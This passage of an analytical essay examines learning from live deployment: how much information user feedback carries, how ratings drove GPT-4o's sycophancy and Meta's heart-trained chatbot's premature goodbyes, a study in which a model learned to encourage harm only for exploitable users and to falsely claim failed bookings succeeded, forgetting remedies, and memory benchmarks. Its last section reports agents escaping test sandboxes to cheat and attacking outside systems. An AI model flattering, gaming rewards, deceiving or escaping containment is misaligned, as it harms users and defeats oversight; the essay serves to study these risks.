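Supporters of live learning can accept this arithmetic and still reject the conclusion that deployment has little to teach. The comparison treats every bit as equally valuable and assumes that deployment would replace pretraining. It would instead come afterwards, when the model already knows most of what another page of text could teach it. If the model assigns 90% probability to each token of a page, the page provides only about 0.15 bits per token, and much of that may concern the author's choice of words. Feedback on the model's own work concerns tasks someone wanted done and mistakes the model makes.

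A few bits of information are enough when the model already has the right behaviour and only needs to use it more often. Picking one habit out of a thousand takes about ten bits ($\log_2 1000$). For example, a coding model already knows how to write code with fewer comments and how to look for an existing library before writing its own. Ratings can teach it to prefer these habits, but because ratings are noisy, it will need far more than ten.

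Facts about a particular firm are much harder to teach through ratings. Suppose an experienced employee knows 5,000 facts that appear in no public text, and each takes 50 bits to specify, for a total of 250,000 bits. An agent that completes 100 tasks a day at the firm and receives a pass or fail for each would need nearly seven years to receive that much information, even if every task had a 50% chance of success and every bit concerned one of the facts. A colleague could write the facts down in perhaps a hundred pages. Ratings are therefore a reasonable way to improve shared habits at level 4, but they are impractical for teaching an agent how a particular firm works at level 5, which it has to learn from what people write and do.

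More information can even be less useful. Malde gives the example of a user who can't log in because her single sign-on credential has expired. If the teacher's hint includes the cause, the student learns to guess that cause without investigating. A filter therefore replaces the hint with advice to search the logs. The new hint rules out fewer possibilities, but the student learns a method that will also work when the cause is different.

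Patel similarly argues that a developer who wanted to extract as many bits as possible from a session could train the model to predict every token in it. The model would then learn to recite the day's events, whereas people get better at their jobs by keeping a few lessons and forgetting most of the rest. An agent that learns at work should also not overwrite everything else it knows to learn from one session. Patel had criticised RL for learning so little per attempt, but he now thinks this may be an advantage, because RL changes the model only as much as needed to get the result.

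So researchers can't tell from the bit count how much a model will improve. They can use it to rule out some goals, such as teaching a model thousands of unfamiliar facts through thumbs up and thumbs down. In other cases, they have to measure how much a session improves the model.

### What a few hundred attempts have taught

The experiment by Fallah and colleagues comes close to such a measurement, because the model went through each of its 100 simulated conversations with a hostile user only once. If each conversation produced one pass/fail verdict, the 100 conversations provided at most 100 bits. The better of the two standard RL methods still raised the model's rate of following its rules by about 0.2 percentage points per conversation. Self-distillation, which used written feedback, raised it by about 0.5 points.

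An 8-billion-parameter model could hardly learn an unfamiliar skill from 100 bits, but this one already followed the rules 54.3% of the time before it was trained and before the hostile user began adapting its attacks. The standard methods mostly restored an ability that the attacks had suppressed, and they did not fully return the model to 54.3%. Written feedback raised it well above that level. In scenarios the model had not seen, the two standard methods averaged about 37%, so part of their gain was specific to the training conversations. All 100 conversations also tested the same kind of skill, so an agent that handles 100 unrelated requests would probably gain much less from each.

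Physical Intelligence's robots are a more realistic case. One robot learned from 1,200 attempts not to fold a shirt with its collar facing down. The verdicts on those attempts provided at most 1,200 bits of information, although the method also uses how long each attempt takes and what the cameras record. That is very little information for a nearly perfect result, but the robot could already fold shirts and was practising only one narrow improvement.

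Cursor has by far the most live data, but it has not published how many sessions or updates produced Composer's gains, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much a session contributes. At one bit per request, Tab's 400 million requests a day provide at most 400 million bits, or 50 megabytes. Most of that information is about what individual programmers happened to want next.

An agent might also learn more from each live interaction by practising in between. Patel cites EfficientZero, a game-playing program that he thinks would probably beat a human novice after both had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours. For every step in the real game, it plays dozens of simulated games using what it has learned so far. This practice lets the program work out more consequences of what it has seen, though it adds no new information about the game. A program can model an Atari game after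 two hours because the game is simple. A firm is much harder to model, so an agent that practised on its own model of one would also reinforce the model's errors.

How much each session teaches matters most when few people share a model. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and Jackson and colleagues argue that live training suits this well because the data comes from the people the model will serve. Suppose a firm has 200 programmers who each react to 50 edits a day, which makes 10,000 reactions a day in total. They would need at least a day and a half to tell whether a new habit of the model's raises the share of edits they keep from 50% to 51%. That is fast enough to be useful if they all want the same thing. A single programmer with her own agent would need more than nine months of daily work to answer the same question, but she could tell the agent in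 one sentence which style she prefers.

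## What happens when user reactions become the reward

Collecting more reactions makes a reward less noisy, but it doesn't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. If people approve of answers that flatter them, a provider with ten times as many users will train its model to flatter more reliably. The success of live learning therefore depends on how closely the reactions a provider counts match the help its users received.

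### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | Who gives it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart | How much the user liked the answer | Within seconds | The few users who bother | Favours warmth and agreement, and counts against justified refusals |
| Implicit feedback, such as keeping an edit or carrying on the conversation | Whether the user went on with the answer or the product | Seconds to about an hour | Almost everyone, usually without meaning to | The same action can have opposite causes |
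| Written correction | What the user thinks was wrong | In the next message or edit | Users who know what they want | The user may be mistaken, or may simply have changed the subject |
| Later outcome, such as a purchase or code still in use after a month | Whether the work served its purpose | Minutes to months | Customers, examiners or the user's own later behaviour | Many other causes affect it, and users who leave supply none |

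Ratings are scarce and come from an unusual sample of conversations. A user who gets a correct answer about her taxes may close the window without rating it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave them when saying goodbye.

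Implicit feedback is far more plentiful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined every user message after the first in 109 real conversations and found that more than half of the messages in the later turns contained some feedback, but training on it gave mixed results. Part of the difficulty is that people continue a conversation both when they enjoy it and when the first answer failed. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users nonetheless provide a signal that language models can't detect. If so, developers can't avoid the problem by replacing users with an AI judge.

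Written corrections are most trustworthy when the user is responsible for the result. Dong and colleagues, who trained Tencent's code-completion model on the code developers kept, base their method on the idea that a programmer must answer for the code she ships, so she fixes a bad suggestion whether or not she liked it. Someone chatting for companionship has no such reason to correct a bad reply she likes. The same company could therefore get good training data from its coding product and poor data from its chatbot.

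### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good judgment. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

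OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed it to several changes combined in one update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

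A simple example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose training combines the main reward with a reward from user ratings, and $w$ is the weight on the ratings:

$$R=(1-w)\,R_{\text{main}}+w\,R_{\text{user}}$$

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user reactions have weight $w$ in the total reward and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the honest answer leads by $0.2-0.5w$, so training favours it as long as $w$ is below 0.4. Raising $w$ from 0.3 to 0.38 keeps the honest answer ahead, but a second increase of the same size, to 0.46, makes training favour the flattering one.

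These figures are invented. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The episode is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to this kind of failure, but it doesn't show that they would have caused it alone.

The failure of OpenAI's checks is better documented. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. In a live A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. A/B tests of this kind rely on ratings, preferences and usage, so they have the same weakness as the reward they are supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

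Later research suggests that preferences from paid annotators can also make models more sycophantic, so dropping user ratings would not fully solve the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among high-scoring answers than among the model's answers overall. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, but in 30% of its best-scored ones. Training then makes agreement more common, even if the people who supplied the preferences never meant to reward it. The paper measured this difference in several models and datasets and found that it predicted which way the models' behaviour shifted.

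### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Han and colleagues published a much more controlled test of live ratings. They trained a reward model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a product may both rate it highly and come back.

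The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them. Han and colleagues then used the model's scores as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts, and gave each at least a million live prompts.

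| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% gain means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The 9.7% gain is statistically uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. The helpfulness score dropped 16%, which is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' claim that the 28% gain is compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained for hearts.

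The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart, because people gave hearts as they left. The model learned to end conversations that the user had not finished. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and got a cheerful goodbye each time. Both versions trained for hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and became more bubbly in tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A reward model can predict reactions almost perfectly and still be a poor target, because training pushes the chatbot towards answers that were rare when the predictions were tested.

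The reward model also gave lower scores to proper refusals, since people seldom thank a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Meta's later work on social chatbots was more cautious about user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team considered user behaviour too noisy to be the main reward, even after extensive filtering, and used the preferences of trained annotators instead. They tried five user signals and kept two, thumbs-up and whether the user replied within ten minutes, to select examples for fine-tuning. They call how to use such signals effectively in RL an open research question.

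Live use still mattered a great deal to the result, because it supplied the conversations that annotators judged and the model trained on. Training on conversations from the latest version, rather than older ones, raised users' depth of engagement by 10.6% in a live test. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. These results support training on live conversations much more strongly than using raw reactions as the reward.

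### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Flattery and farewells affected users in general, but a model might also treat most people well and exploit the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions. Language models played the users and gave the feedback. In each round, the model in training talked to these users, and its weights changed to favour answers they strongly approved of over answers they strongly disliked. The model started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases.

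When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking failed, it claimed success, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

In the more revealing experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest average reward. Suppose the 2% give +1 for encouragement and −1 for good advice, and the other 98% do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96, giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96, and giving each group what it rewards earns 1.00. A developer who looks only at the average would see a small improvement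 in satisfaction.

Users are easier to exploit in this way than paid annotators because they reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, while a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separate set of model weights, as would happen with individual agents that learn on the job.

Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about success and began talking users out of booking, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and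 never showed one when only 2% of users were exploitable.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them reward harm. They admit that the setting with risky actions was unrealistic. They also made the vulnerable users easy to spot by describing them as gullible or dependent, though the effect persisted without those descriptions. The results show what training will do if such users exist and reveal themselves, but not how common this is.

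Six months later, the GPT-4o update confirmed part of the warning when a model trained partly on real users' ratings became sycophantic and still passed its tests. OpenAI also saw cases where memory of a user made the effects worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Neither OpenAI's reports nor Meta's live studies describe a model that singled out vulnerable people, but their main results are averages over many users, where Williams and colleagues would expect such behaviour to be hidden.

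### What recommender systems had already shown

Online feeds and shops have learned from users' live behaviour for much longer than chatbots have. Han and colleagues took their approach from recommender systems such as those of YouTube and Facebook, which treat clicks, views and likes as a noisy but plentiful substitute for asking people what they want. Developers of these systems routinely release a version, collect reactions and retrain. These systems show that learning from weak signals can work commercially at enormous scale.

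A system can also raise its reward by changing its users. Suppose someone clicks on 30% of cooking videos and 20% of angry political ones, but after being shown 20 political videos, she clicks on half of them. A system that optimizes only for the next click will always recommend cooking and get about 30 clicks from 100 recommendations. One that optimizes for total clicks will recommend political videos throughout and get about 44, with 4 from the first 20 videos and 40 from the other 80. The change in her tastes raises the system's reward whether or not she welcomes it. Williams and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 in which recommender systems acquired this kind of incentive.

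Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed system should never stop learning, partly because recommenders affect their users. Continual learning makes sense if the aim is to keep predictions accurate. But when a system keeps adapting to tastes it has helped create, those tastes will also count as evidence that its recommendations were right, because the reward alone can't show whether the system served a preference or produced it.

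A language model could influence users more than a feed can, since it can argue, reassure and respond to objections. But many people use it for tasks whose results they can check, which limits how much it can please them without helping them.

### Safeguards and how far developers have tested them

Supporters of live learning reply that these failures come from crude rewards and that better ones are available. The most ambitious proposal is Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards. Some developers already reward outcomes instead of users' opinions. Lyft and Tencent have measured gains from this in live use, while JD.com's results for its shopping agent come only from old logs. Zhang and colleagues note that purchases are sparse and delayed, so it is hard to tell which part of a conversation led to one.

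Delay makes the best outcomes hard to train on. If a provider updates its model every five hours, as Cursor does, it will have made 144 updates by the time it learns whether a piece of code survived for 30 days, so the data will be far from on-policy. Late outcomes are more practical as a check on faster signals. Han and colleagues used retention this way when they chose hearts. They suggest training directly on retention or trust in future, but warn that long-term signals are much harder to predict from a single answer.

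After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI likewise said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Doing so should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but the video example shows that a longer horizon can also strengthen a system's incentive to change what people want. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was too unstable to settle the question.

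Developers have used combinations of several rewards extensively in live systems, with mixed results. Meta's moderate version received more hearts but was slightly less helpful, while the GPT-4o update upset a balance that had worked before. A weighted sum always lets a large gain in one reward make up for a loss in another. Han and colleagues therefore propose, but did not test, a constraint under which hearts would count only if the answer also scored well for helpfulness. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then earn nothing, however many hearts it attracted.

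Developers can also judge a model by measures that it wasn't trained on. Nie and colleagues compared each new version with the old one using two reward models, one trained on conversations with the public and the other on internal ones. The first scored version 12 higher than the old version in 70.7% of cases, but the second did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, the number of people engaging hardly changed and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had learned to score well on one reward model without becoming more engaging to people. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions improved engagement again. Such tests can reveal that a model has overfitted its reward model, but not that the goal itself is wrong, since a live test of engagement would count unhealthy dependence on a chatbot as a success.

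That judgment requires people with the authority to override good metrics. OpenAI's testers gave the only warning before the April release, and the company promised afterwards to let such concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase for volunteers. Gazi and colleagues, who survey RL systems that interact with people, recommend human oversight of the analysis between deployments, when researchers can revise the reward as well as the model. Such oversight is easier to arrange for a few major updates a year than for several a day. If a tester needs a week to notice that a model has become too agreeable, they can't approve each version of a model that changes every five hours. The provider would have to compare the current model regularly with a much older one to catch gradual drift.

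## Whether a model can keep what it learns, and whether its weights must change

Even with a sound reward, a model gains little from deployment if each new thing it learns makes it forget something it learned earlier. Comparing the model with an older version can reveal these losses but can't prevent them. They happen because the same weights contribute to many abilities, so an update that improves one ability can damage another.

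### How new training overwrites old

Take the coding assistant whose firm has its own query library. Suppose a single score determines how strongly it prefers the library to a handwritten query. The weight $w_1$ counts for every database request, and $w_2$ counts only at that firm:

$$s_{\text{firm}}=w_1+w_2,\qquad s_{\text{elsewhere}}=w_1$$

The right scores are 2 at the firm and 0 elsewhere. Each round of training reduces the error on the requests it contains.

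| Training so far | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Score at the firm | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The firm's requests | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then other firms' requests | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both kinds in turn, many times | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Training on the firm's requests raises both weights equally, because both affect the score there. As a result, the model also favours the library at firms that don't have it. Training on other firms' requests corrects this by lowering $w_1$, which undoes half of what the model had learned about the first firm. A setting of the weights that solves both tasks exists, but training on one task after the other does not reach it.

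This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers described it in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam*, and developed most of the standard remedies for deep networks in 2016 and 2017.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Sutton's group at the University of Alberta showed this in image classifiers in a 2024 *Nature* paper. The classifiers learned to tell two kinds of object apart, then two others, and so on. Accuracy reached 89% on an early pair but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. These figures measure how well the network learned each new pair, not how well it remembered earlier ones. Over time, some of its units had stopped responding to any input, and others had become redundant.

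The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, kept the networks learning by adding a step to ordinary training. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the layers after it. Every so often, it resets a few of the least useful units, giving them new random input weights and setting their output weights to zero so the change doesn't immediately disturb the network. It doesn't reset these units again for a while, so they have time to become useful.

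The method doesn't protect old knowledge and could even harm it, since a unit needed only for a rare task may look useless for a long time. The networks were also tiny compared with language models, so these results don't show whether months of small updates would make a language model worse at learning.

### Remedies for forgetting

The simplest remedy is to mix old data with new. In the example, training alternately on the firm's requests and everyone else's finds the right weights. But if half of every batch is old data, the same amount of new data takes twice as much training. The developer also needs the old data, and a company adapting someone else's model usually doesn't have it.

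Developers can instead limit how far the weights move. One standard method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. If the penalty on $w_1$ in the example is as strong as the error on the new requests, $w_1$ stops halfway, at 0.5, so the model learns less and therefore forgets less. The firm's score falls only to 1.5, but the score elsewhere is still 0.5 instead of 0.

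O'Neill and Partridge describe a more selective method that weakens updates contradicting what the model is confident about. This greatly reduces forgetting, but they object that some confident beliefs need correcting, for example after a country elects a new president. They also describe models with many separate memory slots, where training changes only the slots that new information activates much more than ordinary text does. This works if knowledge can be separated, but networks generalise partly by reusing the same features for different purposes.

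### SEAL and the limits of self-editing

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (June 2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT tested whether a language model could learn to write its own training material. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage, writes statements that follow from it, and trains an adapter on them. It then answers questions without seeing the passage, and RL reinforces the statements that led to the best answers.

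A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised its score to 33.5%, and adding statements the model wrote before any RL raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of RL, the model's own statements raised the score to 47.0%, compared with 46.3% for statements from GPT-4.1. When the model trained on 200 passages together, it scored 43.8%.

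These gains show that a lesson's wording affects how well training can store it, but not that the weights are the best place to keep it. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could easily understand when the text was in its prompt, so a searchable copy would probably have worked better.

When the model learned passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse but never collapsed. Its training did not reward it for remembering them. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each edit for damage and rejects or weakens the harmful ones, so the model may also fail to learn some new material.

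SEAL is also slow. Testing one set of statements takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to train a model and then question it. A round of RL tested five sets for each of 50 passages, which would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time. Every passage also needs questions with known answers, which ordinary work rarely provides.

### Layers that learn at different speeds

In *Nested Learning*, which Google publicised in November 2025, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose another approach, a chain of layers that update at different intervals. They point out that in today's language models, the attention mechanism, which relates tokens in the context to each other, adapts to every new token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge stay fixed after training. In their design, fast layers absorb recent material and slow ones preserve older knowledge, some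 of which can return to the fast layers after they lose it.

The researchers adapted Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, the models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. An ordinary model, without the new layers, did well with either language alone but much worse when it learned one after the other. So new material can interfere with old even when both are only in the context. A model with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the results the ordinary model got on each language alone.

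The complete design, Hope, replaces ordinary attention with a compressed memory and loses exact details. Behrouz and colleagues trained small models from scratch and tested whether they could find a specific line among many similar ones in a 16,000-token text. Hope succeeded 14.8% of the time, while an ordinary transformer did 61.4% of the time. A version of Hope that kept attention reached 60.8%.

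Behrouz and colleagues write that forgetting is not "solved" in general, and attribute it to a network's limited capacity. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, since the two weights in the example had room for both tasks. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), which builds on their design, warns that forgetting can still occur when all the layers update at once. If one layer updates every 500 tokens and another every 2,000, both change at token 2,000, and neither keeps the older version.

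O'Neill and Partridge object that a developer has to choose the number of speeds and the intervals by hand, with little to guide the choice. But the general idea doesn't depend on Hope. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes confining frequent updates to a small part of the weights as a practical way to balance stability and adaptability. Some developers already use adapters, which can do this.

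### What it costs to run a personal model

Even if a personal model never forgot anything, it would be expensive to run. To produce a token, a chip has to read the weights it needs from memory. When 100 people use the same model at once, the chip can read a weight once and apply it to all their requests, but with 100 personal models it has to read 100 different sets of weights. Storage is a problem too. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million personal copies would need 16 petabytes, and the leading models are much larger.

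An adapter avoids most of this cost. In the common low-rank design, a layer with the shared weight matrix $W$ computes, for customer $u$,

$$y=Wx+B_uA_ux$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $y$ its output. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. $A_u$ might have only eight rows and $B_u$ only eight columns, for a total of 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The server can process $W$ for all customers together and then add each one's small correction. A million adapters the size of the smallest in Schulman's experiments (three million weights, or six megabytes, each) would fit into six terabytes.

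An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so the provider has to retrain every customer's adapter when it changes that model. The provider also has to test each adapter and undo bad updates.

O'Neill and Partridge expect thousands and eventually millions of specialised models. They argue that a general model risks damaging its unrelated abilities whenever it learns, while a model that handles only insurance claims has few other abilities to damage. This makes sense for a narrow task, but an agent that does an employee's whole job has more abilities that learning could damage. They admit that such jobs are harder, because an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on.

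### Learning from feedback with fixed weights

An agent can avoid damage to its weights by leaving them unchanged and storing its lessons as text, as supporters of long context and notes propose. *Learning on the Job* measured how much an agent gains from this. In each of four rounds, the agent attempted the same 97 customer-service tasks for a bank once each, looking up rules in about 700 policy documents. After an attempt, it could save a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" in a searchable memory.

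In one condition, the agent found out only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The table gives the average success rate over the four rounds.

| Model | No memory | Success or failure only | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

With corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, well above its result with its own notes.

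A correction contained the solution to a task the agent would soon see again, so part of the gain came from looking up solved cases. The agent still had to recognise each case, because the simulated customer behaved differently every time. But its lessons didn't help with new tasks. In the first round, agents with memory did about as well as agents without it, even though late in the round the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks. *Learning on the Job* attributes this to the test, in which each task depends on its own rule. The agents learned to handle particular situations, but the experiment doesn't show that they got better at banking support in general.

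Storing a rule did not guarantee that the agent would use it correctly, either. After Mistral Large solved a task in the condition with corrections, it solved the same task in the next round only 65% of the time. The company behind the memory system conducted the study, running each condition once and using feedback that was never wrong.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed so that experience should help an agent with new problems. It covers six kinds of work: querying a database, programming in one code repository, forecasting sales, predicting disease outbreaks, mapping the radio channels in use, and playing poker. Problems of the same kind share a hidden pattern. For example, the database has obscure table names and stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent answers 40 questions about it and earns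 more reward if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

A stronger model would score higher even if it learned nothing. Each system therefore runs twice, once with access to its experience and once starting fresh on every problem. The normalised gain is

$$g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{experience}}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

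where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible average. If a system averages 0.40 when it starts fresh and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, it has achieved 25% of the possible improvement.

| System | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
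| Notepad the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. In their results, the full history did better than ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it with the same model. They also tested sequences of only tens of problems, and the full history of six months of work would not fit in a context window.

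The best system clearly improved at forecasting sales and mapping radio channels, but hardly improved at poker, programming and predicting outbreaks. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. Asawa says in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026) that some agents struggled to revise what they knew about the database even when told that it had changed.

None of the systems updated its weights, so the benchmark can't show whether doing so would work better. Asawa expects weight updates to have more potential, but says researchers don't yet fully know how such systems fail. He also reports that Anthropic's Fable model, managing its own memory, later outperformed systems built on Opus and Sonnet, so some of the weaknesses may come from the models rather than from the use of text.

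*Continual Learning Exam* found that newer models still have much room to improve. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five connected assignments, such as reviewing, repairing and documenting a chip design, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical system's score by 5.3 percentage points, but the second attempt might have helped even without feedback. The low scores also reflect how hard the work is, since an agent can fail an assignment without forgetting anything.

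### Facts, rules and practised skills

In these experiments, stored text preserved facts and explicit rules well, including when it was passed from one model to another. None of the experiments shows that text can store a skill learned through practice, like the robot's improved shirt folding, which Physical Intelligence trained into the weights. The poor poker results don't prove that text can't store such skills. One sentence is enough to describe an opponent who calls every bet, so the agents' trouble was noticing or using the pattern.

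Changing the weights worked better in the few direct comparisons, from the CLaaS and OpenClaw-RL experiments, but these used only simulated users. A stronger model with well-written notes might close much of the gap.

### Shared models and individual agents

For a shared model at level 4, forgetting looks manageable. The provider has only one model to serve, receives many kinds of request in every batch, and can mix in old data or discard a bad version. The main uncertainty is what happens over many updates. A model updated every five hours gets about 1,750 updates a year. If each update lowered the model's score on some old ability by 0.01 percentage points, no single test would detect the drop, but the total loss would be 17.5 points. The provider could recover by returning to an older checkpoint or starting from a new base model, but would have to repeat some of the learning.

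An individual agent at level 5 has a harder problem, because its work is narrower and it has much less old data to mix in. In SEAL, the closest test of this kind of learning, the model still lost some of what it had learned. Adapters could make individual agents affordable, but they don't guarantee that an agent will keep earlier lessons when it learns a new one. For a firm's facts and rules, notes are currently the better-tested choice. The reason to update an individual agent's weights would be to teach it skills that nobody can write down. Testing whether that is worthwhile would require comparing the same strong model with good notes and with a trained adapter over months of work, which none of these studies did.

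## Safety, consent and law when training happens in the live world

A months-long test of that kind would let an agent make mistakes with a real firm's files, customers and money. Anyone who could send the agent a message could influence its training, its safety tests would go out of date, and confidential work would become training data. Developers have partial solutions to all of these problems, but most of the solutions slow learning or limit what the agent can learn from.

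### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a difficult cybersecurity test escaped the isolated computers they were supposed to work in. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the test's answers. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before, and the agents rarely gave up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents coordinated the attack over several days.

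Anthropic found four smaller incidents among its own tests. In each one, an outside partner had accidentally connected the test to the internet, and a Claude model whose instructions described a simulation attacked real systems. In the most serious case, harmful software ended up on 15 outside systems.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had not properly isolated experimental systems. The complaint mentions at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia, and OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety.

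OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their RL. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. After another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error in September, OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In April, the company had already frozen changes to all its production environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of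 them.

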